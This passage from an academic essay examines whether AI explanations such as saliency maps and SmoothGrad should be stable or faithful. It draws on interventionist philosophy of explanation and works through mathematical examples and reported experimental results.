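Ghorbani and colleagues themselves state the main objection to requiring explanations to be stable. If a saliency map changes because the network is fragile, the saliency method is working correctly and the flaw is in the network.

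Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the weaknesses of an explanation method from those of the model. They point out that stability tests often use neighbours that the model does not treat as similar. In one example, the classifier mislabelled about half of the copies of an image that had been barely altered by noise. Their measure counts two inputs as similar only if they are close together, receive the same label and have nearly the same score for that label. The measure averages the change in the explanation over such inputs.

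This measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for accurate and inaccurate models, while the order changed under earlier measures. For chest X-rays, one model was 94.5% accurate and the other 76.5%. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but did worst on a test of faithfulness, so making explanations more stable may make them less faithful.

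The measure addresses only part of the objection, because a model can give two inputs the same score for different reasons. The rippled line has an output of 0 at x = 0 and 0.0035 at x = 0.0031, but its gradients at those points have opposite signs. Kiourti and colleagues' measure would class these inputs as similar and count the change in a perfectly accurate gradient against the method. Sengupta and colleagues make a related assumption in a theorem that limits how far an explanation can drift when the model is robust. Their proof assumes that the explanation depends only on the model's output, which is not true of the gradient.

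Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reply more directly that an explanation meant for understanding may have to be more stable than the model. Interventionist philosophers similarly prefer generalizations that continue to hold under many changes.

The reply changes what the explanation is about. An attribution of 1 for the rippled line describes the trend around x = 0, not the response to the smallest changes there. The reader has to know this and how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. The neighbourhood also has to resemble the inputs the overseer will meet. A summary of nearby behaviour is a sensible guide if those inputs vary only through ordinary scanner noise, but an attacker who chooses the inputs will most likely pick the rare exceptions that the summary leaves out.

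Most importantly, the reply works only if the model has some consistent behaviour to report. The function f(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x) has the ripple but no underlying trend. Its average slope over many ripples is close to zero, so an attribution that captured only the stable trend would assign x almost no influence, even though the output depends entirely on x.

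## Whether deeper explanations leave dependencies out

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's suggestion that an explanation may have to vary less than the model resembles a view in the philosophy of science about what makes some explanations deeper than others. Newton's explanation of the tides, for example, is deeper than the explanation that salt dissolved because someone put it in water. Interventionist philosophers think an explanation is deeper when the generalization behind it holds under a wider range of changes. Their account supports leaving out dependencies, such as those that vanish after a slight change, only under certain conditions, and part of it supports adding more.

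### Answering what-if questions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give every explanation the same form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

therefore Y = y

The first line gives the actual values of the variables that do the explaining. The second is the explanatory generalization, which relates those variables to the outcome Y. The last is the fact to be explained. One of their examples is an equation for the height of a plant:

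Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer and U stands for unknown sources of error. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a plant that received 10 litres would have been about 4 centimetres shorter if it had received 8 litres.

A generalization relating a plant's height to the amount of water it gets can explain something only if it is invariant under at least some testing interventions. An intervention on the water is a change that affects the plant's height only through the amount of water. Watering with a high-pressure hose that damages the plant does not count, because the damage also affects the height. An intervention tests the generalization if the generalization predicts that the plant's height would differ from its actual height. The generalization is invariant under that intervention if the plant would really reach the predicted height.

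The generalization is meant to let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It does not have to be a law of nature, and it may have exceptions. A generalization must pass at least one test to explain anything, and those that do can differ in depth.

An attribution φ can fit this form if the reader also knows the model's output f(x). Together they give the generalization f(x − I) ≈ f(x) − I·φ, which predicts the output after subtracting I from the input. Choosing the distribution of I when measuring infidelity therefore means choosing a range of interventions, and so does choosing how widely to smooth an explanation.

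This also settles the case of f(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x), which oscillates slightly but has no trend. An attribution of zero predicts that changing x will not change the output. So however stable it is, it has no testing interventions and explains nothing.

### Seven ways of being more invariant

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another that explains the same outcome:

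1. It is more accurate over the same range of interventions. An example is Galileo's law of free fall with a better value for the strength of gravity at that place.
2. It holds over a wider range. Special relativity holds at speeds where Newton's laws fail.
3. The two ranges overlap only partly, and the actual values lie more squarely within its range. It might hold when X rises or falls, for example, while the other holds only when X falls.
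4. It holds throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, and not just at scattered points.
5. It depends less on how someone changes the variables. The total amount of water predicts height badly if most of it arrives on the last day of the season, so an equation with a variable for each week's water does better.
6. It is less sensitive to background conditions, meaning conditions that it does not mention.
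7. It includes, as variables, conditions that the other generalization leaves in the background.

Hitchcock and Woodward think a generalization is sensitive to its background because it leaves out a variable that matters. In the interesting cases, then, a less sensitive generalization also includes more variables. Two considerations matter most for fragile dependencies: the neighbourhood requirement, which favours stability, and the addition of variables, which favours reporting more.

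### Holding throughout a neighbourhood

The neighbourhood requirement excludes generalizations that are right only by luck. With heights in metres and times in seconds, Galileo's law is roughly h = 4.9t². Suppose someone drops a ball from 10 metres and explains the time it takes with a doctored version of the law, adapted here from Hitchcock and Woodward's general formula:

h + (h − 10)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

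The extra term is zero at 10 and at 20 metres, so the doctored law gives the right time for both heights. It even passes a test in which someone raises the ball from 10 metres to 20. But for 11 metres it gives 0.64 seconds when the true time is 1.50, and for 15 metres it makes t² negative, which is impossible. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that such a law does not explain the fall at all.

The requirement supports stability to some extent, because an explanation must also hold at neighbouring inputs. However, the neighbourhood can be tiny. On the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the gradient at zero gives the generalization y = 11x. If an overseer accepts errors of up to 0.001, this holds for every x within about 0.00085 of zero. The fragile dependency therefore meets the requirement, but the explanation it gives is shallow because its range is so narrow.

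The trend y = x, which leaves out the ripple, gives a deeper explanation only for an overseer who can accept errors as large as the ripple. If errors of up to 0.01 are allowed, the trend holds for every x, while y = 11x holds only within about 0.0019 of zero. If only errors of up to 0.001 are allowed, the trend fails for about 94% of inputs. Like the doctored law, it then holds only in scattered intervals, each 0.0002 wide and spaced about 0.003 apart. The full formula is the longest of the three, but it is exact for every x and so is the most invariant by either standard.

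### Adding variables

Galileo's law would fail on Mars, or on Earth if the planet's mass or radius changed. Newton's second law and his law of gravitation together give, for short falls:

h = (GM/2r²)t²

Here M is the planet's mass, r is its radius and G is the gravitational constant. The formula gives a time of 1.4 seconds for a 10-metre fall on Earth and 2.3 seconds on Mars. It still holds when M or r changes because both are now variables. Hitchcock and Woodward call adding variables in this way perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, because the point of explaining an outcome is to show what it depends on.

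The same reasoning supports reporting fragile dependencies. For the CT tool misled by a few bright specks, a generalization that relates the score only to the region's brightness leaves out the specks' position, so it fails when they move. A generalization that includes their position still holds. It is more invariant, although the tool's dependence on the specks is as fragile as before.

An added variable deepens an explanation only if the outcome depends on it. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine joining Galileo's law to a law about gases. The combined law covers more phenomena, but someone who wants to know why a stone took three seconds to fall learns no more from it than from Galileo's law alone. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that a generalization gains depth from its scope, which is the number of systems it covers. A rule about a nerve circuit found in both snails and humans covers more systems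 than a rule about a circuit found in one species of snail, but that does not make it deeper.

This distinction supports the view that explanations of an AI model should cover nearby inputs. Giving a fixed model a slightly different scan is an intervention on its input, so nearby scans belong to the range of invariance. Whether other models have the same dependency is a matter of scope.

Adding variables can also make an explanation less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that a deeper theory of plant growth might not reproduce the simple equation exactly, even under the conditions that equation was devised for. They see the same conflict in economics, where older institutional studies often describe firms accurately but explain little, and newer theories explain more by ignoring the details of particular firms.

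Unlike a plant's, an AI model's exact formula is available to anyone with access to its weights. An explanation with more variables loses accuracy only if its author has to approximate, usually to keep it readable.

### An invariant law with an unstable gradient

A preference for invariant generalizations does not directly justify a preference for stable attributions. The law y = x² holds for every x, so no intervention on x can break it. But its gradient is 2x, which is 2 at x = 1, 6 at x = 3 and −2 at x = −1. The gradient's Lipschitz ratio is 2 everywhere, and its max-sensitivity within a distance r is 2r. An overseer who compared only the attributions at 1 and −1 would see the feature's influence reverse, although the same law holds at both points.

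The gradient of y = x² changes with x because it measures the curve's slope at a single point. At x = 1, the slope gives the approximation y ≈ 1 + 2(x − 1), which is accurate to within 0.01 only when x is within 0.1 of 1. An attribution can therefore be unstable even when the underlying law is simple and fixed.

A stable attribution can also come from a false generalization. The average slope of y = x² between −1 and 1 is zero, so a reader relying on that average could wrongly conclude that x has no effect there.

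An overseer who wants an invariant explanation of a curved dependency may do better with a rule or a plot of the curve than with a more stable attribution. Such an explanation is easy to give for x² but much harder for a neural network with thousands of inputs, where there may be no short formula. Attributions are popular partly because they can be computed for almost any model, but this convenience doesn't make them deeper explanations.

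### Breadth and guidance

Many interventionists use "stability" in yet another sense, calling a generalization stable if it holds across a range of background circumstances. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue that this usage conflates two virtues. A generalization has more breadth if it holds in more circumstances, and more guidance if it explicitly states the circumstances in which it holds.

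One example of breadth is an imaginary gene that makes people take risks. Mary has the gene and goes bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping is true only where people can find and afford a jump. The claim that it causes risk-taking is broader because it is true in all those circumstances and many others.

Their example of guidance is the claim that high cholesterol causes heart disease, when only low-density cholesterol does. A claim that names the low-density kind applies to exactly the same cases of disease, but readers can also see that it doesn't apply to patients whose cholesterol is high-density.

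An explanation can handle a fragile dependency with a broad claim or with one that gives more guidance. On the rippled line, the broad claim is that the output rises with x, which leaves out the ripple and is wrong for some very small changes. A claim that gives more guidance is that the output always rises when x rises by more than 0.02, but may fall when x rises by less. It also leaves out the shape of the ripple, but it marks where the omission becomes unsafe.

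Blanchard and colleagues argue that, on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, an explanation is deeper only if it offers more guidance, meaning that it answers more what-if questions. For example, pregnancy can cause a blood clot in the lungs by causing thrombosis. Thrombosis also has other causes, so the claim that thrombosis causes such clots is broader than the claim that pregnancy does. But the two claims answer different what-if questions, one about thrombosis and the other about pregnancy, so neither answers more in any clear sense. If Blanchard and colleagues are right, omitting a fragile dependency to gain breadth does not make an explanation deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's measure, the best-known interventionist one.

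Blanchard and colleagues think breadth is still valuable and that the right balance depends on the goal. They imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and harms others, and there is no usable way to tell which. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" covers every patient it cures. Limiting the claim to the first group leaves out some of those patients but protects others from harm. Similarly, an overseer can accept a broad explanation when its exceptions do little damage, but needs a narrower one that can guide decisions when a single exception could be serious.

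### Leaving out what the outcome does not need

Imbert (2013) objects in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* that measuring depth by invariance rewards irrelevant information. His test case is the law of areas, under which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation uses a general theorem about rotation, which relates the change in a system's angular momentum to the turning force on it. Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun and exerts no turning force, so the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out area at a constant rate. One can use the same theorem to calculate what would happen if a sideways force acted on the planet or if there were more bodies.

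Newton's geometrical explanation divides the planet's path into short steps that take equal time. Without a force, the planet would continue in a straight line and sweep out a triangle equal in area to the one before. The pull towards the sun shifts the far corner of this triangle parallel to its base, which doesn't change its area. Only the direction of the pull matters, so the explanation leaves out the strength of gravity.

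Each explanation covers some what-if questions that the other does not, so comparing their ranges of invariance does not show which is deeper. Imbert thinks the geometrical one is better because it leaves out the strength of gravity, which is irrelevant to the law of areas. He proposes measuring depth by the range of circumstances in which the explanation implies the outcome would still occur. Removing an unnecessary premise widens that range.

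He acknowledges that this measure cannot work alone, because every fact would then be its own best explanation. He also sees that it conflicts with Hitchcock and Woodward's measure, which ranks explanations higher for including more physical information, while his ranks them higher for leaving it out. He concludes that theirs is better suited to explanations people use for control.

Imbert's argument supports omission more strongly than anything in Hitchcock and Woodward's list, but it removes irrelevant information, which need not be fragile. Suppose a lender uses the rippled line to score applicants and approves scores above 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.7 scores between 0.69 and 0.71. Any x above 0.51 is enough for approval, so the explanation can leave out the ripple. An applicant with x = 0.505 scores 0.512 and is approved, while one with x = 0.507 scores 0.498 and is rejected. The trend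 alone gives both of them a passing score, so it cannot explain the rejection. The ripple is equally fragile in all three cases but is irrelevant only in the first. Like the ripple in the rejected case, the bright specks in the CT scan are relevant, so the explanation has to include them.

### When further detail makes no difference

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a more exact condition for dropping detail. He was answering critics who argued that, on his view, fundamental physics would always explain events better than a higher-level science such as economics. His answer relies on conditional irrelevance. Detailed variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given some coarser variables, when three things are true:

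- Changing the coarser variables can change the outcome.
- Changing the detailed variables can also change the outcome.
- Once the coarser variables are fixed, no further change to the detailed ones makes any difference.

The standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. Changing a target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, so the shade matters in one sense. But as long as the target stays red, changing its shade, for example to maroon, has no effect. An explanation of the pecking can therefore mention that the target is red and leave out the shade.

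The less detailed explanation also conveys more here. Someone who hears that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet does not learn that it would have pecked at maroon. Woodward counts this as an omission, because the explanation does not fully represent how the pecking depends on colour. Using a more general variable is therefore different from leaving out a dependency, and can report one more fully.

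For the lender, the exact value of x is conditionally irrelevant to approval once x is known to be above 0.51. The exact value matters between 0.49 and 0.51, where small differences can change the decision. If the overseer wants to explain the exact score instead of the decision, the ripple matters for nearly every applicant. Woodward stresses that irrelevance is always relative to an outcome, so the overseer must settle which outcome to explain before deciding whether to omit a dependency.

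The condition is also strict, because it fails if even one further change to the details makes a difference. Testing random alterations to a scan therefore cannot show that the condition holds. Woodward treats complete irrelevance as a limiting case and accepts that it may be uncommon.

Even when the condition holds, leaving out the finer detail is optional. An explanation that lists every shade and states which ones cause pecking shows what the pecking depends on just as well, though less economically. In practice, the reason to prefer the coarser explanation is often that people can produce it. Woodward counts only explanations that someone can exhibit, so saying that the stock market's behaviour must follow from physics in principle does not explain it. Similarly, a network's weights determine the answer to every what-if question about its outputs, but a developer who hands over the weights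 has not exhibited any of those answers.

### Depth in explanations of AI

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies the interventionist account to AI models. On his definition, an explanation of a model b's output for the input x₁ is a generalization G that is right, within a chosen error ε, for x₁ and for at least one input x₂ with a different output:

G(x₁) = b(x₁) ± ε and G(x₂) = b(x₂) ± ε, where b(x₁) ≠ b(x₂)

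Several popular tools do not give a full explanation. A saliency map, for example, shows which pixels matter but gives no rule that connects them to the output. Buijsman still thinks such maps are useful for finding faults. If a map shows that a classifier relies on the sky to identify tanks, a developer can tell that something is wrong without a full explanation.

Another tool, LORE, gives a rule for the actual decision and separate examples of what would change it. It might report that a loan applicant with an income of 800 was refused and would have been approved with an income above 900, without showing what would happen at incomes between those two figures.

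The definition sets a low bar, and an exact copy of the model would pass it. Buijsman thinks such a copy would still be a poor explanation, and he uses three measures of depth to show why:

- **Abstraction.** A classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. Buijsman prefers to explain this by the fact that the image is mostly yellow, because a list of particular yellow pixels would probably not cover other images with the same fault. The variable must not be so abstract that it includes irrelevant alternatives. If a pigeon pecked at a red target, it is unhelpful to explain that it met either a red target or food.
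- **Breadth.** A classifier recognized a fish called a tench by the fingers around it, because in the training photographs people were usually holding the fish. The explanation that an irrelevant feature was strongly correlated with the right answer can also apply to a hiring system that rejects women.
- **Accuracy.** The generalization should predict the model's outputs with as little error as possible.

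Hitchcock and Woodward would say that covering the hiring system as well widens the explanation's scope but doesn't deepen its account of the fish classifier. Buijsman gives another reason to call the broader explanation deeper, and this one fits their account. The broader explanation treats the training data as a variable, just as Newton's law treats the mass of the planet, so it covers what would happen if the data were different. A developer can then infer that adding photographs of tench without fingers would help.

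Buijsman concludes that a small decision tree may explain a model better than a larger, somewhat more accurate one. This directly supports leaving dependencies out, even real ones. However, he does not say how much less accurate the smaller tree can be, and he wants experiments to test whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do. His argument also favours trees with few, general rules, and these may still include fragile dependencies. For instance, a general rule about adversarial examples could describe fragile behaviour that many models share.

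### What the listener may want to change

The accounts so far assume that invariance is valuable. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) try to derive that value from what an explanation does for the listener. In their model, a speaker tells a listener about a cause of some fact. The listener then updates his beliefs and chooses an action, and the explanation is good to the extent that it improves his expected result.

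Often the speaker does not know what the listener will want to do. For this situation the researchers use what they call a manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change, and he wins if changing it can reverse the fact. The value of picking the variable X is

value(X) = Σ P(u) · M(X, u)

Here u is a possible set of background circumstances and P(u) is its probability. M(X, u) is 1 if some change to X would reverse the fact in those circumstances and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability that the listener wins.

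One of their examples is a house fire that needs both a thatched roof and a drought. Suppose that 20% of houses have thatched roofs and droughts occur 60% of the time, independently of the roof. Changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought, so its value is 0.6, and changing the weather makes a difference only for thatched houses, so its value is 0.2. The speaker should therefore mention the roof. If either cause were enough, the values would be 0.4 for the roof and 0.8 for the drought, and the speaker should mention the drought. This agrees with experiments in which people tend to cite the rarer cause when an outcome needs both causes and the more common one when either is enough.

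In the model, invariance is useful to a listener with no particular plan because a dependency that holds in more circumstances gives them control more often. This is also a reason to omit fragile dependencies. If changing the bright specks would alter the CT tool's reading in 1 of 1,000 scans, and changing the visible blood would alter it in 900 of them, the dependency on the specks has a value of 0.001 and the dependency on the blood has a value of 0.9.

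But in the game, the circumstances that actually occurred have no special weight. A developer who wants to correct the reading of one particular scan faces a different decision, for which only the specks may be worth knowing about. Harding and colleagues allow for this in another version of the fire example, where the listener owns a thatched house nearby and is deciding whether to replace the roof. Learning that the thatch was a cause would rule out as many possibilities as learning that the drought was one, but only the fact about the thatch would help him decide. On this model, the case for omission therefore depends on the listener's goal, such as debugging or understanding.

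Long explanations also take effort from both the speaker and the listener. Suppose two roommates have both been drinking Bob's milk. If explaining took no effort, the best explanation would name both, because Bob could then confront both. If naming the second roommate takes more effort than it is worth, the speaker should name only one. Likewise, an explanation should omit a low-value dependency when the effort of reporting it outweighs what the listener is likely to gain.

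Omissions can mislead, however, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and asks a friend why Charlie is cross. The friend mentions only the lateness. Bob already knew he was late, but he can now infer that the birthday was not a cause, because the friend would have mentioned it if it were. When the omitted cause is real, the same reasoning leads the listener to a false conclusion. For example, someone who hears that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet may conclude that it ignores every other shade of red.

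A radiologist could make this mistake with an explanation that leaves out fragile dependencies. If she assumes it is complete, she will conclude that the specks had no effect. In the researchers' model, the inference is weaker when the listener knows that a fuller message would have taken too much effort to give. The radiologist can likewise avoid the mistake if she knows that the explanation covers only dependencies that survive small changes, and knows how large those changes are.

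## What smoothing an explanation removes

Developers usually make an attribution more stable by smoothing it, which means averaging it over a neighbourhood of inputs close to the original. Influences that stay the same across those inputs remain, and influences that keep changing sign mostly cancel out. The width of the neighbourhood therefore affects which influences are removed. Some researchers have proved that smoothing can make an attribution more faithful, and others that it can make one less faithful; both results hold because the researchers compare the attribution with different things.

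### How SmoothGrad works

The best-known smoothing method comes from *SmoothGrad* (2017). To explain an image classifier's score for one image, it takes three steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise is Gaussian, so small changes are more common than large ones, and its standard deviation σ is the width of the smoothing.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at each noisy copy.
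3. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

In symbols:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + zᵢ)

Here ∇f is the gradient and zᵢ is the noise in copy i. The paper recommends about 50 copies and a noise width of 10–20% of the range of pixel values.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this average from the expected gradient, E[∇f(x + z)], which the average approaches as the number of copies grows. Unlike the expected gradient, an average over 50 copies varies by chance from run to run.

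SmoothGrad was designed to clean up saliency maps, in which the influential pixels often look scattered at random. But the *SmoothGrad* paper leaves open whether this scatter is noise or accurately reflects how the network works.

Yeh and colleagues point out that the expected gradient is also the exact gradient of a second model, which averages the original model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad is therefore perfectly faithful to this smoothed model for very small changes to the input. Its faithfulness to the original model depends on what the smoothing removed.

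### A dependency that keeps reversing

Consider a model with one steady dependency and one that oscillates:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂)

At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (2, 5). Smoothing doesn't affect the 2, because x₁ has the same influence everywhere. It multiplies the 5 by exp(−(50σ)²/2), which is 0.044 for a width σ of 0.05, so SmoothGrad gives about (2, 0.22). The table shows what attributions smoothed at different widths predict when x₂ rises from 0.

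| Width | Attribution of x₂ | Predicted change for a step of 0.01 | Predicted change for a step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 5 | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.41 | 0.044 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 3.03 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| *True change* | | *0.048* | *−0.013* |

For the small step, the raw gradient is almost exactly right, and the smoothed attribution of 0.22 misses nearly the whole effect. For the large step, the raw gradient predicts a big rise that does not happen, and the smoothed attribution is much closer. The two are equally accurate for a step of about 0.037. As on the rippled line, which one is more faithful depends on the size of the change the overseer asks about. Subhash and colleagues also note that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness.

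These figures are for the expected gradient. With 50 copies, the smoothed influence of x₂ typically differs from its expected value by about 0.5, which is more than the influence itself, so about a third of runs would give it the wrong sign.

### A large effect in a narrow place

Now replace the oscillation with a spike of height 3 and width 0.01, centred at x₂ = 0.5:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3 exp(−(x₂ − 0.5)² / (2 · 0.01²))

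At x₂ = 0.51, the spike adds 1.82 to the output, as much as raising x₁ by 0.91 would. The gradient for x₂ is about −182. SmoothGrad with a width of 0.1 reduces this to −0.29, which implies that moving x₂ to 0.52 would lower the output by 0.003, but the output actually falls by 1.41. An overseer who saw only the smoothed attribution, (2, −0.29), would think x₂ hardly mattered there.

Smoothing also makes the spike appear to matter where it does not. At x₂ = 0.6 the spike has flattened out, so small changes to x₂ have no effect and the raw gradient is zero. SmoothGrad gives −1.8 because blurring turns the spike into a low, wide hump, and 0.6 lies on the hump's slope. The smoothed influence of x₂ is six times as large at 0.6 as at 0.51.

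The oscillation and the spike are both fragile dependencies, but leaving them out has very different consequences. The oscillation never moves the output by more than 0.1 in either direction, while the spike can move it by 3, so an attacker could exploit the spike.

### Smoothing without a gain in stability

Averaging gradients over a wider range of inputs does not always make an attribution more stable. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) reports that for a cubic function, widening SmoothGrad reduced faithfulness and left stability unchanged. For y = x³, the gradient is 3x², and SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ turns it into 3x² + 3σ². The added 3σ² is the same for every input, so it moves each attribution further from the true gradient without changing the difference between any two attributions.

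According to the paper, changing the smoothing width can make explanations of an exponential function both less faithful and less stable. For y = eˣ, SmoothGrad multiplies every gradient by exp(σ²/2). At a width of σ = 1, this makes each attribution 65% too large and increases the differences between attributions by 65%. The gradient of eˣ only rises, so averaging can't stabilize it as it does an oscillating gradient, whose rises and falls cancel.

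On images, smoothing can also introduce errors. If a pixel is black, the noise makes it darker than black in half of the copies, which is impossible in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that samples outside the valid range add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share of up to about 12.6% in a simple experiment.

Bansal (2020) found in *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* that many attribution methods can produce dramatically different maps when a user changes one common setting. A smoothed map is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the smoothing width.

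### Two theorems on when smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues proved two results about smoothing, which apply to any attribution and not just the gradient. Writing φₖ for the smoothed version of an attribution φ, the result about stability is:

max-sensitivity of φₖ at x ≤ average max-sensitivity of φ around x

The average uses the same weights as the smoothing. If the attribution jumps at only a few nearby points, this average is much lower than the worst value, and smoothing helps most at those points.

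However, the theorem does not guarantee an improvement at every input. In the spike model at x₂ = 0.7, the raw gradient for x₂ is zero throughout the surrounding area, so its max-sensitivity within 0.01 is also zero. Smoothing with a width of 0.1 raises that max-sensitivity to about 0.12.

The result about faithfulness is:

infidelity of φₖ at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · average infidelity of φ around x

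The two constants describe the model and the attribution together:

- **C₁** is small when the model responds to a change in much the same way at neighbouring inputs, while the attribution's predictions vary a lot. It is the average squared difference between the model's responses at x and at its neighbours, divided by the average squared error from using the neighbours' attributions at x.
- **C₂** is small when those errors have different signs and cancel out. It is the square of the average error divided by the average squared error, so it is never more than 1.

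C₁ and C₂ are both worst-case values over all inputs. Smoothing provably improves on the neighbourhood average when C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) is below 1.

The paper states the theorem for C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but this condition is too loose because the denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. If C₁ were 0.5, the formula would put a negative limit on infidelity, which is an average of squares and cannot be negative. The proof also drops a term that, if kept, changes the denominator to (1 − √C₁)² and gives a valid limit for any C₁ below 1.

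The oscillating model shows how much the condition depends on the change. Suppose the overseer asks about a step of 0.5 in x₂ and smooths with a width of 0.05. The model responds to this step nearly the same way everywhere, but the gradient's predictions range from −2.5 to 2.5. C₁ is then below 0.001 and C₂ is about 0.005, so the theorem guarantees that smoothing reduces infidelity to about 1/200 of the neighbourhood average.

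For a step of 0.01, C₁ is close to 1 because the model's response varies about as much as the gradient does. The original theorem does not apply, and smoothing makes the attribution much worse. At x₂ = 0, the smoothed attribution's infidelity is about 500 times that of the raw gradient.

### What Yeh and colleagues measured

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on handwritten digits from MNIST, small photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger ones from ImageNet. They averaged each attribution over 200 copies of the image, with each pixel shifted by up to 0.2, and measured max-sensitivity for pixel changes of up to 0.1. The results are averages over 50 images. The arrows show the effect of smoothing.

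| Images | Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Guided Backprop | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

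For the MNIST rows, the researchers measured infidelity by replacing the whole digit with a noisy blank image. For the other rows, they removed square patches and multiplied each attribution by the pixel values, so the numbers are not comparable between datasets.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improved both infidelity and max-sensitivity for every attribution and dataset, but some values in the table did not change to two decimal places. The gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15, and Guided Backprop's infidelity on ImageNet stayed at 0.15. Smoothing never made either measure worse, and on MNIST it greatly improved both.

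The researchers rescaled every attribution to the same length before measuring max-sensitivity, and to its best-fitting size before measuring infidelity. The results therefore show whether smoothing improved the relative influence assigned to different pixels, but not whether it made the raw numbers more accurate, which the worked examples test.

Two other results show the limits of smoothing. When the researchers increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. On ImageNet, the attribution they computed to minimize infidelity for square patches had by far the lowest infidelity, at 0.04, but the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33. Moderate smoothing can make a poor attribution more faithful and more stable, but the most faithful attribution may still be unstable.

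### Proofs that smoothing has a cost

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proved that the stability of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has stable explanations without smoothing. For other models, the paper proved that smoothing makes explanations strictly more stable but may make them less faithful. It proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad and supported it with tests of six explanation methods on four types of network.

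Yeh and colleagues guarantee an improvement only under certain conditions, so this is consistent with their result. A method can reduce faithfulness in some cases and increase it in others, as the steps of 0.01 and 0.5 do in the oscillating model.

Tan and Tian's positive results also depend on their definitions. The rippled line is robust, but its gradient is unstable. A stable gradient requires a model whose gradient, as well as its output, changes slowly. On the cubic curve, smoothing leaves the differences between attributions unchanged, so smoothed attributions cannot be strictly more stable on every measure.

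In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) proved a limit on how much the saliency maps for the same input can differ between models whose training sets differ in a single example. For SmoothGrad, this limit shrinks as the smoothing width grows. Ye and Farnia stress that stability across retrained models does not protect a map against adversarial changes to the input.

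They defined the fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed map and the raw gradient, and proved that

fidelity error ≤ Λ · σ · √m

where m is the number of input features and Λ depends on the network's weights. The limit grows in proportion to the width, but the error itself need not. In the oscillating model, a limit of the same form is 250σ. The actual distance at x₂ = 0 is 4.78 for a width of 0.05 and never exceeds 5, however wide the smoothing.

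Ye and Farnia give more direct evidence of a trade-off. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the networks' maps for the same test image. Smoothing made the two networks' maps more alike but moved them further from the raw gradients. Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Ye and Farnia favour fidelity for debugging and stability for learning about the world.

### Whether the grain is noise

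Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take up the question that SmoothGrad's developers left open. They trace the graininess of saliency maps to the network's own sharp transitions, which ReLUs help create.

To test this, they trained networks that differed only in their activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. They used a rounded version of the ReLU and sharpened it step by step. As it approached a true ReLU, the gradient maps became grainier on average, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of image from a subset of ImageNet. They repeated this with ten random seeds for each dataset. The results are good evidence that much of the grain is a real property of the network, and that smoothing removes information about it.

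This information may not matter much to an overseer. A grainy map shows that the network has sharp transitions but not how much they change the output, and on the rippled line they barely change it.

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a smoothed explanation as the gradient of a smoother substitute model, f̃, and define the explanation gap as

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where the integral runs over the training data. The raw gradient involves no substitute, so its gap is zero by definition.

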